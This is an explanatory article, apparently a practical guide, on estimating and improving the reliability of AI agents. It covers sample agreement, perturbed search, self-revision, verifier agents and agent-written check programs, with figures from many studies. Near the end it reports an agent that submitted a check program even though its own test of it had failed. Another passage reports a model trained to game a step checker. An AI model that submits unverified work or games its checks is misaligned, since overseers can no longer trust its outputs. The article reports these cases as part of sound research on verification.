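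Methods that do not compare samples also did worse on self-consistent errors, which the model repeats across samples. When Llama judged whether its own answer was true, AUROC fell from 0.76 for varying errors to 0.63 for self-consistent ones. Tan and colleagues also trained a small program, called a probe, to recognise errors from the model's internal activity. Its score fell from 0.92 to 0.79.

In tests of nine Qwen and Llama models, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. A larger share of their mistakes would therefore pass an agreement check. Althoubi found that reasoning makes wrong answers coincide more often, which may increase that share further.

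A second model can expose some of these errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Adding a probe on a second model raised the score for detecting Llama 3.1 8B's self-consistent errors from 0.79 to 0.87. A builder who cannot see inside the models can still compare their answers. *CoE* (2026) points out that two models can each have zero entropy and still disagree, which neither model's entropy would reveal.

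### High agreement on hard questions

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tested what happens when a system trusts any answer with high agreement. On a graduate computing course, 53 participants collected 265,000 samples from three OpenAI models, taking 50 samples per question and recording the most common answer. The table covers GPQA-Diamond, the graduate-level science questions, with an agreement threshold of 80%. The ranges for gpt-4.1-mini come from three groups of participants.

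| Model | Wrong, all answers | Coverage at 80% agreement | Wrong, among those answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-nano | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 48–49% | 59–67% | 36–43% |
| gpt-4.1-mini, step-by-step prompt | 42% | 59% | 28% |
| gpt-4.1 | 52% | 77% | 48% |

The largest model, gpt-4.1, passed the threshold most often, yet 48% of the answers that passed were wrong. Withholding the other 23% of its answers lowered the error rate by only 4 percentage points. The threshold worked much better for gpt-4.1-mini with a step-by-step prompt, but Ding did not try that prompt on gpt-4.1.

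A stricter threshold would not have made gpt-4.1's answers reliable. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) later analyzed the same data and found that the answer was right in 59% of the 227 cases where all 50 of the model's samples agreed.

The 48% figure is less precise than it looks because the participants wrote their own prompts and may have shared code, nobody recorded which model versions they used, and some of the benchmark's listed answers may be wrong. Ding therefore repeated the comparison on 48 questions with known model versions. Both gpt-4.1 and gpt-4.1-mini got 48% right, but gpt-4.1 reached 80% agreement on 81% of the questions, compared with 63% for gpt-4.1-mini. This supports the finding that gpt-4.1 gave more consistent answers without being more accurate, though 48 questions are too few to determine how much less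 reliably its agreement indicates a correct answer.

The main study did not include models trained to reason, but a small check on newer Claude models found a similar pattern. With ten samples per question, Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of the 48 questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong. For the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6, 20% of the high-agreement answers were wrong.

Some of the agreement came from the position of the options. When Ding shuffled them, gpt-4.1-mini's most common answer had the same content in every order for only 35% of questions, and gpt-4.1's for 56%. An agent that chooses from a list should therefore get the list in a different order on each run, because a preference for one position can otherwise look like confidence in an answer.

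Different models can also agree on a wrong answer. When gpt-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option in 10 of 15 cases. This is consistent with Tan and colleagues' 9.6%, because that figure also counts questions that the second model got right. Their questions also had free-text answers, which allow more distinct wrong answers than four options do.

### Why samples agree on a wrong answer

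Zhang and colleagues asked how much of the agreement on wrong answers needs a special explanation. If a model chooses the same wrong option 80% of the time, about 80% of its samples will agree on that option, even if no sample influences another.

To test this, they estimated the model's preferences on each question from other sets of samples for that question. They then simulated independent samples with those preferences and kept the simulated sets in which a wrong answer won. Their measure is

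φ = average agreement in simulated wrong sets / average agreement in real wrong sets.

A φ of 1 means that fixed preferences and independent sampling account for all of the agreement. In Ding's data, φ ranged from 0.81 to 0.93 on GPQA-Diamond and from 0.59 to 0.78 on AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems. Zhang and colleagues took new samples from five open models on both benchmarks, and φ ranged from 1.00 to 1.06 across the ten cases. They traced the excess over 1 to estimating preferences from few samples.

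φ may have been lower in Ding's data because the participants used different prompts, and a model can prefer different wrong answers under different prompts. The open models received a single fixed prompt. When Zhang and colleagues let preferences vary between sets of samples, the simulation produced more than enough agreement on AIME. But every gpt-4.1 result came from the course and every open-model result from the fixed procedure, so the effect of the prompts cannot be separated from that of the models.

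If fixed preferences cause an error, running the same prompt more times will not expose it, but changing the conditions might. Zhang and colleagues compared two sets of 50 gpt-4.1-mini samples, usually from different participants, on each of 178 GPQA-Diamond questions. The most common answer differed in 40% of the pairs. Even when at least 98% of the first set agreed, the second set had a different most common answer 17% of the time.

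### Changing the agent's search path

An agent that searches for evidence can vary its searches as well as its wording. If all five runs use similar queries, they may retrieve the same misleading notice and agree for that reason. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning*, Soudani, Zamani and Hasibi (2026) deliberately disturb the search to see whether the answer stays the same.

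The agent first answers the question normally. For each further run, the program makes one of three changes, chosen at random:

- It rewords a search query from a random step of the original run.
- It stops at a random step, has the agent treat the evidence so far as unhelpful or misleading, and has it search again.
- It has the agent check the final answer against a summary of the documents, and search again if the answer fails.

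The agent then continues as usual. Its confidence score is the share of disturbed runs that end with the original answer. For the flaw-checking agent, a reworded query might return a second call to the vulnerable function.

Soudani and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B in five agent designs, on 500 questions from each of three datasets. The method's average AUROC was 0.82, compared with 0.74 for ordinary repeated runs and 0.58 for semantic entropy. Ten disturbed runs retrieved about 25 different documents per question, compared with 15 for ordinary runs. With only three disturbed runs, the method scored about as well as ordinary sampling with ten.

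The method's gain in deciding when to abstain looks smaller given how hard the questions were. It chose correctly between answering and abstaining 80% of the time, compared with 74% for ordinary repeated runs. But the agents answered only about 28% of the questions correctly, so always abstaining would have scored about 72%. The tests also used small models and questions with short answers. Changing the search cannot be expected to correct a misconception about what counts as "affected", because the agent will apply the same misconception to the new documents.

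Disagreement between agent runs is also harder to interpret than disagreement between plain answers. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) note that some uncertainty comes from tools and changing surroundings. Two runs may differ because a search engine returned different pages, and provenance records can show whether that happened. Lin and colleagues also warn that a score on the final answer comes too late to prevent an early mistake. This matters more for an agent that changes files along the way than for one that only reports a verdict.

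### Choosing a threshold and reporting agreement

Agreement between samples is most useful when errors vary between runs, as invented version numbers often do, and when the samples disagree on more than a few questions. Sampling can also stop once a consensus forms, which in a simulation by Ding cut the number of samples by 60% without raising the error rate.

The withheld cases need to go to a person or system that handles them better. Ding also simulated passing low-agreement questions to larger models. Accuracy peaked at 36%, below the 40% from always using gpt-4.1-mini, because gpt-4.1 was no better at the hard questions. Bahuguna tried accepting an answer if at least 75% of eight samples agreed, and otherwise voting over 64 samples. For Qwen2.5-7B, this used 37% fewer samples than always voting over 64, with almost identical accuracy (36.8% and 36.9%).

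To choose a threshold, the company needs reports that resemble the ones the agent will receive and whose correct answers are known. It should run the agent on them the same way it will in use, and record the coverage and error rate at each level of agreement. It should then check the threshold on a second set of reports, because the threshold may have looked good on the first set by luck. If 5 of 100 delivered verdicts in the second set are wrong, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%. Some methods provide a statistical guarantee for a threshold, but they rely on assumptions about how new cases resemble the test cases. The company should repeat the test whenever it changes the model, the prompt or the documents.

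The company should not report "100% agreement" as "100% likely to be right". In the example with 150 misleading reports, unanimous verdicts are right only 88% of the time, so agreement overstates their accuracy. Three-to-two verdicts have 60% agreement but are right 71% of the time, so agreement understates theirs. The range of possible agreement also depends on the number of options. With two possible verdicts and five runs, agreement cannot fall below 60%.

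A more accurate note to the reader would be "All five runs agreed. In our tests, 88% of unanimous verdicts were right." The 88% is still an average over many reports. In the example, unanimous verdicts are almost always right on the ordinary reports and almost always wrong on the misleading ones, and the reader cannot tell from the votes which kind of report this is.

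## Having the agent review and revise its own answer

Unlike voting, reflection lets the agent change its answer. The agent may replace a right answer with a wrong one, so a review helps only if it corrects more answers than it makes wrong.

### Three procedures

In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had one model write a draft, criticise it and rewrite it. The model repeated this cycle for up to four rounds, with the earlier drafts and criticisms in its context, and stopped early if a criticism included a signal to stop. In one example, the model wrote a program that added up the numbers from 1 to n one at a time. It then criticised the program as slow, suggested the formula n(n + 1)/2, and rewrote the program to use it.

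Generic criticism helps less than specific criticism. On a task that involved reversing the sentiment of a text, ChatGPT scored 43.2 with specific criticism, 31.2 with generic criticism and 0 with none. On school mathematics, self-review raised the three models' scores by at most 0.2 percentage points. ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good in 94% of cases, although only about 75% of its answers were right.

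In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), the agent starts the task again instead of editing its answer. After a failed attempt, the model writes a short lesson about what went wrong, and the next attempt begins with the most recent lessons, usually one to three, in its context. In a text game about household chores, the agent often acted as if it held an object that it had never picked up. With lessons carried over, it completed 130 of the 134 tasks within 12 attempts.

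This method needs a signal that an attempt has failed. In the game, an attempt counted as failed if the agent kept repeating an action with the same result or took more than 30 actions. The flaw-checking agent has no such signal when it returns a confident but wrong verdict.

Chain-of-Verification checks a draft through separate questions. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, describe four steps:

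1. The model writes a draft.
2. It writes questions that would test the facts in the draft.
3. It answers the questions without seeing the draft.
4. It rewrites the draft to fit the answers.

The method hides the draft because a model tends to repeat a mistake that is already in its context. In one example, a list of politicians born in New York included Hillary Clinton. Asked separately where she was born, the model answered Chicago, and it dropped her from the final list. On 56 questions of this kind, the method cut the average number of wrong names per list from 2.95 to 0.68, but the number of right names also fell, from 0.59 to 0.38.

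Hiding the answer seems to help newer models a little too. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models on mathematics, science and common-sense questions. The models flagged 55% of their wrong answers when they could see the answer and 59% when they checked it through separate questions with the answer hidden, without raising more false alarms.

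*Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that a model may confirm its own mistake if it answers the questions from memory. For example, a flaw-checking agent that has made up a version number may repeat it when asked "Which versions are vulnerable?", so it should reopen the notice to answer.

### Reviews with and without external feedback

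Researchers call revision without external feedback "intrinsic self-correction." Early papers often reported gains from "self-correction" when the agent had received external feedback on whether its answer was right.

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran the same kind of review with and without the answer key. The table shows the percentage of correct answers after up to two rounds.

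| | First answer | Revised with the answer key | Revised without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common-sense questions | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

In the runs with the answer key, a program compared each answer with the correct one and sent only the wrong answers back for revision. The model never revised a right answer, so its accuracy could not fall. Without the key, the model had to decide which answers to keep, and its accuracy fell in all four cases.

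An answer key can let an agent correct its mistakes without reviewing its work. The flaw-checking agent has only two possible verdicts, so if someone told it which 200 of its 1,000 verdicts were wrong, it could correct them all by switching them, without rereading anything.

Shinn and colleagues used such a key in their question-answering test to tell the agent when its answer was wrong. In *Self-Reflection in LLM Agents* (Renze and Guven, 2024), nine models answered 1,000 exam questions. After each wrong answer, the model was shown the correct one while it wrote advice to itself. A program then blanked out the answer in that advice, and the model tried again. Accuracy rose for every model, but only wrong answers got a second attempt, so the procedure could not turn a right answer into a wrong one.

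Weak first prompts also inflated the early results. One of Madaan and colleagues' tasks was to write a text that used 20 to 30 given concepts. When Huang and colleagues repeated it with the original prompts, revision raised the share of concepts covered from 53.0% to 61.1%. When they put clearer instructions in the first prompt, the first drafts covered 81.8%, and revision lowered this to 75.1%.

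Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reviewed the research on self-correction in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* They set aside studies that used answer keys or weak first prompts, and found no major study among the rest in which a model improved its answers to general tasks just by criticising them, except on tasks whose answers are unusually easy to check. Revision worked well when the model had reliable external feedback, such as the result of running a program.

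The models in both papers are now old, but the papers' objections still apply to new claims. The objections also suggest how to set up the flaw-checking agent. If it can search the code or run a program that compares version numbers, it should do so before giving its first verdict. The review can then use feedback that requires a draft, such as the result of opening the file that the draft says contains the vulnerable function.

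### Counting repairs and losses

Each revision changes accuracy by a simple rule:

new accuracy = old accuracy + wrong-to-right changes − right-to-wrong changes,

with both kinds of change counted as shares of all the answers.

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, published these counts for five models that reviewed their own answers without external feedback. One task was to set variables to true or false so that they satisfied a list of logical conditions, and another was to answer difficult multiple-choice reasoning questions. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

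| | Logic, wrong to right | Logic, right to wrong | Multiple choice, wrong to right | Multiple choice, right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 32.5 | 2.1 | 8.5 | 9.75 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.9 | 0 | 12.75 | 13.25 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 14.5 | 0.4 | 7.0 | 3.25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 22.6 | 0.4 | 15.5 | 9.75 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.0 | 0 | 4.0 | 2.9 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 first solved 75.6% of the logic problems. Review raised this by 17.9 points to about 93.5%, without making any correct answers wrong. On the 400 multiple-choice questions, review corrected 51 answers (12.75%) but made 53 correct ones wrong (13.25%). Accuracy therefore only fell from 35.0% to 34.5%, and those two figures alone don't show how many answers changed.

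The better an agent is to begin with, the more right answers a review puts at risk. If the agent's accuracy is a, and the review repairs a share f of the wrong answers and spoils a share s of the right ones, the review helps only if

f(1 − a) > sa.

If an agent is right 80% of the time, revision reduces its errors only if it repairs wrong answers at more than four times the rate at which it spoils right ones, because there are four right answers for every wrong one. Samanta and colleagues report that one of their methods repaired 10.8% of wrong answers and spoiled 3.9% of right ones, which they describe as fixing more than it breaks. At those rates, the flaw-checking agent would repair about 22 of its 200 wrong verdicts and spoil about 31 of its 800 right ones, raising its errors from 200 to 209. The method would reduce errors only for an agent with an accuracy below about 73%. These rates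 are averages over eight models, though, and a more accurate model might spoil fewer answers.

### Answers that are easy to check

Finding values that satisfy 40 logical conditions takes a long search, but checking a proposed set only requires testing each condition. If a condition fails, the model has a specific reason to change its answer, and if none fails, it has a good reason to keep it. This probably explains why the models in Stav and colleagues' study changed so few correct logic answers to wrong ones. A model can rarely use such a direct check to detect a wrong option in a multiple-choice question.

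Stav and colleagues also compared 23 kinds of reasoning task. Two stronger models had scored each kind for how easy its answers are to check and how much reasoning it needs. Reviews tended to help more on tasks with checkable answers (a rank correlation of 0.65) and on tasks that needed more reasoning (0.54). Accuracy rose by 12.7 points on arithmetic with dates and times, and fell by 4.3 points on film recommendations. The pattern is only approximate, as the largest gain, 16.2 points, was on logic-grid puzzles, which scored below average for ease of checking but very high for reasoning.

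The comparison also has a problem that Kamoi and colleagues warned about. On the multiple-choice questions, the first prompt required a one-letter answer, while the revision prompt allowed step-by-step reasoning. Some of the gains may therefore come from the extra reasoning, which the models could have done the first time. The study also didn't compare revision with other uses of the same number of model calls, such as taking a vote among repeated answers.

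On harder, expert-level questions from Humanity's Last Exam, the first prompt did ask for step-by-step reasoning. All five models still gained 1.2 to 7.0 points on review, though only two of the gains were statistically significant. Claude Haiku 4.5 got 11.0% of the questions right at first. On review, it lost 8.5 points by changing right answers to wrong ones and gained 11.0 points on other questions. Many of its right answers were probably lucky guesses, which it replaced with new guesses on review.

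When the flaw-checking agent reviews its own answer, it can easily check whether version 2.4.1 falls in the range "before 2.4.1", or whether a particular file calls the vulnerable function. The claim that no file calls the function is much harder to check, because the agent would have to repeat the whole search. Review should therefore help less with "not affected" verdicts that rest on such a claim, and those verdicts do the most damage when wrong.

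### A comparison with human revision

*Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) gave people and models the same questions, then showed them an earlier answer that they could keep or change. The five main models date from 2024 and early 2025 and include GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. In one task, participants chose which of four explanations matched a given answer to a mathematics question. People's average accuracy rose from 83.0% to 88.0% on the second attempt, while no model's accuracy changed by more than 1.4 points.

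Tao and colleagues also had each model answer all the questions again without seeing its earlier answers. If reviewing an answer is useful, the revised answers should be better than these fresh ones. Over ten runs, four of the five models did about equally well either way on the mathematics task, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did worse when it revised its answers (80.9%) than when it started fresh (82.9%). When the models guessed the rating given in a film review, all five models' revised guesses were further off than their fresh ones.

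On questions about the order of events, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored significantly higher with a review (54.8%) than with a fresh attempt (53.0%). This contradicts the paper's statement that no model gained significantly from revision.

Reviewing their answers did not help two newer models on the mathematics task. GPT-5-mini's score fell from 96.8% to 96.4% after a review, which could be chance, and GPT-5.2's fell from 84.2% to 83.1%. These tests, over five runs, compared the first answer only with the reviewed one, not with a fresh attempt.

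The human results also lack a control. Tao and colleagues report no test in which people answered again without seeing an earlier answer, so some of the improvement may come from practice. In part of the study, people revised other people's answers. If the averages include those cases, some of the gain may come from a second opinion.

From these results, Tao and colleagues argue that a model cannot become less uncertain about the right answer by rereading its own, because it receives no new information. The logic problems are a counterexample. A fresh attempt is as accurate on average as the first, so it should spoil about as many right answers as it corrects wrong ones. When Claude Haiku 4.5 reviewed its answers, it corrected 42 and spoiled none. The problems already listed all the conditions it needed, and the review added the work of checking them.

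On multiple-choice reasoning, the two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected 51 wrong answers and changed 53 right answers to wrong ones, as one would expect from a fresh attempt. The studies do conflict over DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which gained 3.75 and 5.75 points in Stav and colleagues' test, while none of Tao and colleagues' models gained more than half a point on the mathematics task.

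Newer models may be better at reviewing, but GPT-5.2's result suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. The tasks also differed, and Stav and colleagues' first prompt left more room for improvement. Tao and colleagues' review prompt presented the earlier answer as another annotator's and told the model to agree or disagree, which may encourage changes. When they repeated the film task with a prompt that allowed a change only if the model identified a specific error, the models changed far fewer answers and lost less accuracy. Separating these explanations would require running both sets of tasks on the same models with the same prompts, which nobody has done yet.

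### Finding, locating and repairing an error

To revise an answer successfully, an agent has to notice that the answer is wrong, find the step where it went wrong, and produce a better one.

Models detect some of their own errors. On Tao and colleagues' mathematics task, the main models changed wrong answers between 3 and 21 times as often as right ones, compared with only 0.9 to 1.6 times on the film ratings. The mathematics result is not conclusive evidence of detection, because models tend to be less consistent on questions they get wrong, so a fresh attempt would also change more wrong answers than right ones.

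In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) tested three older models on school mathematics problems. GPT-3.5 recognised 82% of its wrong solutions and Claude 3 Haiku only 10%, yet both corrected a little over a quarter of their wrong solutions when told to check their work and fix any errors. Li concludes that recognising errors and correcting them are largely separate abilities. But Li showed the models only their wrong solutions, so a model that rejected everything would have scored 100% on recognition. The correction figures also leave out any right answers that a review would have made wrong.

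Samanta and colleagues found that, over all rounds of review, their models flagged 75.7% of wrong answers and did not flag 74.9% of right ones. With each further round, they flagged more of the wrong answers but also more of the right ones.

Models can locate their errors more easily when they write their reasoning in separate steps. Samanta and colleagues had models write one labelled step at a time, identify the first wrong step, and restart from just before it. Depending on the model, between 36% and 90% of these restarts came before the first real mistake. When the models instead had to quote the faulty part of an unbroken text, the range was 17% to 67%. No human had marked where the mistakes were, so the researchers relied on the judgement of three Claude models, which all agreed in 68% of cases.

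Restarting from before the first mistake led to a right answer 2.7 times as often as restarting from after it. Some of that difference may arise because models find their mistakes more easily in easier problems. Still, going back too far is the safer error, because the agent only repeats some work instead of building on the mistake. The flaw-checking agent should reopen the notice if there is any doubt about its earlier reading.

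A model's own guess about where it went wrong can make it less likely to fix the error. In Li's tests, GPT-3.5 repaired 26.8% of its errors without such a hint and 15.5% with one, and Claude 3 Haiku repaired 29.1% without and 12.8% with. Li writes that the hints hurt all three models, but DeepSeek repaired 5 of its 30 errors without a hint and 8 with one. Thirty errors are too few to show that hints help, or to support Li's broader claim that stronger models repair fewer of their errors.

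Making the model classify its errors on a form doesn't solve this. In *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing*, Zhou (2026) had the small model Qwen3-8B retry 100 difficult questions after being told its answers were wrong. In one version it reflected in free text, and in the other it had to choose from five types of error on a form. It got 50% right with free text and 38% with the form, a difference that could be due to chance. But with the form, its first diagnosis was a problem with the answer's formatting on 96 of the 100 questions, and on 58 it repeated that diagnosis in every attempt. Builders who use such a form can detect this problem by checking whether the diagnoses vary.

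To test only how well models repair wrong answers, Tao and colleagues told them whether each answer to the mathematics task was right or wrong. A model that ruled out its first choice and picked at random from the other three would repair 33.3% of its errors. DeepSeek-R1 repaired 41.3%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 37.2% and GPT-4o 33.4%, while Mistral Large and Llama 3.1 405B repaired only about 17%. All five kept at least 97% of their right answers. The feedback helped the weaker models mainly by leading them to keep right answers, and the same effect made the early results with answer keys look so good.

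### Deciding when to allow a revision

Any check that the company can describe in advance belongs in the first prompt. If the agent tends to misread version ranges, the company should tell it from the start to quote the range and compare the installed version with it.

When reviewing its answer, the agent should keep its verdict unless it can point to specific evidence against it, such as a contradicting passage, a failed condition, or a new tool result. General requests to look for problems are riskier. In Huang and colleagues' tests, Llama 2's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 62.0% to 43.5% when they asked it to report any serious problems, and to 58.0% when they asked it to verify its answer and explain. None of the prompts they tried raised accuracy.

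One round is usually enough when there is no external feedback. Tao and colleagues tried up to five rounds on the mathematics task and found almost no improvement after the first. In Huang and colleagues' test, GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. More rounds make sense if each brings new feedback, as in the household game, or if the model can easily identify what is missing. When Madaan and colleagues asked models to include a list of concepts in their text, the average score rose from 29.0 to 40.3, 46.7 and 49.7 over three rounds.

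The company can find out whether a review helps by running it on reports with known answers and counting how many verdicts it corrects and how many it makes wrong. With only two possible verdicts, every change does one or the other, so the review helps only if more than half of the verdicts it changes were wrong. An agent that is right 80% of the time and changes verdicts at random would make four verdicts wrong for every one it corrected.

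The counts also help show whether the result could be luck. If the agent changes 40 verdicts, correcting 22 and making 18 wrong, the difference could easily be chance, but 30 corrected and 10 made wrong would be good evidence that the review works. Once the agent is in use, the company should keep both versions of each changed verdict and the reason for the change. It could also send reports with changed verdicts to a person, since a change is a sign that the agent was unsure.

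In these counts, over-revision shows up as many repairs and many losses with little or no net gain, as with Claude Haiku 4.5's 51 repairs and 53 losses. A very high rate of change is a warning sign even for tasks without a single right answer. In the word game Codenames, where the model gives a one-word clue to help a partner pick out certain words, Haiku replaced 98.7% of its clues on review, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. But Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite replaced 85% of its clues and its score rose from 1.20 to 1.29, so a high rate is a reason to check the results before dropping the review.

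## Having a separate verifier agent accept or reject the answer

A verifier agent only accepts or rejects the answer it receives, so unlike a review, it cannot turn a right answer into a wrong one. If it accepts a wrong answer, the company delivers an error it would have delivered without the verifier, although readers may trust the answer more because it passed a check. If it rejects a right answer, the company has to get an answer some other way.

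### What a second agent adds

A separate agent starts with an empty context, without the first agent's misreadings. The company can also tell it to look for reasons the verdict is wrong, give it other tools, or run it on another model.

Koren (2026), in *Theorist Toolbox*, tried three levels of checking on one problem in economic theory, how to design payments that discourage people from manipulating university grades. In the first version, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote a proof alone, under strict rules such as marking any step it had not proved. In the second, GPT-5.5 tried to refute Claude's claims, while a person sorted the objections and simulations tested some of the results. In the third, a team of agents divided the work, and a part counted as finished only when a reviewer agent approved it.

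The two-model version uncovered three false claims of its own, including one that the payments would balance. The reviewer agent rejected one whole part of the third version. The proof Claude wrote alone looked the most finished but had been checked the least. But one person ran this on one problem, and that person and the simulations also helped, so we can't tell how many errors the second model would have found by itself. Koren warns that the mathematics is still unverified, so nobody knows how many errors remain.

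A verifier adds little when it shares the first agent's misconception. If both assume that any project containing the vulnerable library is affected, the verifier will find the library in the list of installed versions and accept the verdict.

### Choosing a design

The verifier can run on the same model as the first agent. This is easy to set up and may be enough to catch slips that vary from run to run. Catching a misconception calls for a different model, but even different models share many errors. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies of automatic verifiers. In one of them, nine leading models acting as judges provided about as much information as two independent judges would. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44 by the formula for correlated votes.

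A verifier can check only the final answer or each step that led to it. Checking each step shows where a run went wrong and can catch a correct answer reached by bad reasoning. But each extra check can also reject good work. If a verifier wrongly rejects 2% of correct steps, and these mistakes are independent, it will reject 18% of runs with ten correct steps. Step checkers can also respond to wording more than logic. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers trained a model to score well with a step checker, and 43% of the gain in its score disappeared when they rephrased its answers.

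A builder also has to decide whether the verifier sees the first agent's reasoning. Seeing it makes some mistakes easy to find, such as a note that reads "up to 2.4.1" beside a passage that reads "before 2.4.1". But it can also lead the verifier to stop checking too soon. Liu and Gao found that models tended to move on when a note said a safety check was present, and a paragraph of reasons contains many such assurances. The evidence for hiding the reasoning is mostly indirect. It comes from experiments like that one and from the small gains from hiding a draft during self-review. The company could get some of both benefits by giving the verifier only the report and the sources, recording its verdict, and then showing it the reasoning.

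A verifier can rely on judgement alone or use tools. Without tools, it can notice that a conclusion does not follow from a passage, but it must be able to search the folders itself to notice that the first agent's search left one out. Some tools, such as a program that compares version numbers or a mathematical proof checker, settle a question outright. Others return evidence that the verifier can misinterpret.

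### One check on the 1,000 reports

The agent got 800 of its 1,000 verdicts right. Suppose the company adds a verifier that accepts 30% of the wrong verdicts and rejects 10% of the right ones.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| Wrong verdicts | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| All verdicts | 780 | 220 | 1,000 |

The company delivers 780 verdicts, of which 60 (7.7%) are wrong, compared with 20% before the check. The verifier rejects the other 220, of which 80 were right. If a person spends half an hour on each rejected verdict, the company pays for 110 hours of work and finds 140 errors. The same person would find about 44 errors in 220 reports picked at random, so the verifier is good at selecting reports for review even though more than a third of its rejections are mistakes.

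In general, if a share e of the answers is wrong before the check, and the verifier has a false acceptance rate of f and a false rejection rate of g, the share of accepted answers that are wrong is

ef / (ef + (1 − e)(1 − g)).

This is lower than e whenever f and g add up to less than 1. A verifier that accepted 70% of verdicts at random would have an f of 0.7 and a g of 0.3, which add up to 1, so 20% of the verdicts it accepted would still be wrong.

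A false acceptance rate is an average over different kinds of error. The verifier in the table might miss 30% of every kind. Or it might catch all 140 of the slips, misreadings and invented facts, and accept all 60 verdicts that come from a misconception it shares with the first agent. The table would look the same either way, but in the second case, running a similar verifier again would not catch any of the 60. To tell the cases apart, someone has to read a sample of the wrong verdicts the verifier accepted.

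### How often model-based verifiers err

Many published error rates for verifiers come from research on training, in which a verifier scores a model's answers and the model learns to produce more of whatever the verifier accepts. The verifier's mistakes can therefore spoil the training. Gupta and Joshi conclude that language-model verifiers are biased towards accepting answers. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, one such verifier accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones.

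Some verifiers reject right answers more often than they accept wrong ones. AceMath-7B-RM, a small model trained to score mathematics, accepted 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of right ones. The wrong answers in this test were artificially corrupted, which may make them easier to spot than a model's natural mistakes. An ordinary program that compared answers with an answer key on MATH-500 accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of right ones. Programs of this kind reject right answers mainly because they fail to recognise them in an unexpected form, such as "0.5" for "1/2".

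The next table applies these rates to the 1,000 reports.

| Verifier | Verdicts delivered | Wrong among those delivered | Right verdicts rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 780 | 60 (7.7%) | 80 |
| Language model on MATH-500 | 738 | 67 (9.1%) | 130 |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 490 | 4 (0.8%) | 314 |
| Program with an answer key | 717 | 0 | 83 |

The company can't reproduce the last row, because it has no answer key for new reports. Most of the model-based verifiers in the survey were also given a correct answer to compare against, so a verifier without one may do worse than the second row suggests.

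A verifier's error rates also depend on the agent it checks. In another study that Gupta and Joshi describe, a verifier without reference answers rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a stronger one, presumably because the stronger model's mistakes were harder to see. Suppose the company upgrades its agent and errors fall from 200 to 100, but the verifier's false acceptance rate rises from 32% to 83%, as it did in that study. The verifier would then accept 83 wrong verdicts instead of 64. The company should test the verifier again whenever it changes the agent.

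The same verifier made most of its false rejections on hard problems. It rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% to the easiest quarter. A person who handles the rejected reports will therefore get mostly difficult ones, and half an hour may be too little for each.

Verifiers can also be misled by the text they read, so acceptance is weaker evidence when an outsider wrote some of that text.

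### Checks that agents write as code

An agent can also write a program that does the checking. The company can run the program on every verdict at almost no cost, and the same verdict always gets the same result. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents write such programs. Each agent received a task's instructions and access to its environment, and had to write a program that would return "pass" or "fail" for any attempted solution. The 222 tasks involved calling software tools, changing the state of an application or repairing code. The researchers then ran the programs on solutions the agents had not seen, 1,566 valid and 3,427 invalid.

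Unlike model-based verifiers, these programs were more likely to reject a valid solution than to accept an invalid one. They rejected 79% to 96% of invalid solutions but accepted only 21% to 70% of valid ones, depending on which of 19 models wrote them. Those written by GPT-6-astra, which ranked first overall, rejected 94.6% of invalid solutions and accepted 67.4% of valid ones.

One task required an agent to submit a credit card application and record why an account was closing. GPT-6-astra wrote a program to check solutions against a list of permitted tools, but the list omitted a harmless query that reads the customer's dispute history. All nine valid solutions used that query, so the program rejected them. GPT-6-astra had tested the program on its own solution, which did not use the query. That test also returned "fail", because GPT-6-astra had used up its allowed runs, but it submitted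 the program anyway.

Yin and colleagues examined the records of nine models and found that programs that rejected everything, like this one, caused between 88% and 96% of all false rejections. Many programs accept nearly all valid solutions and some accept none, so the 67.4% figure does not describe a typical program.

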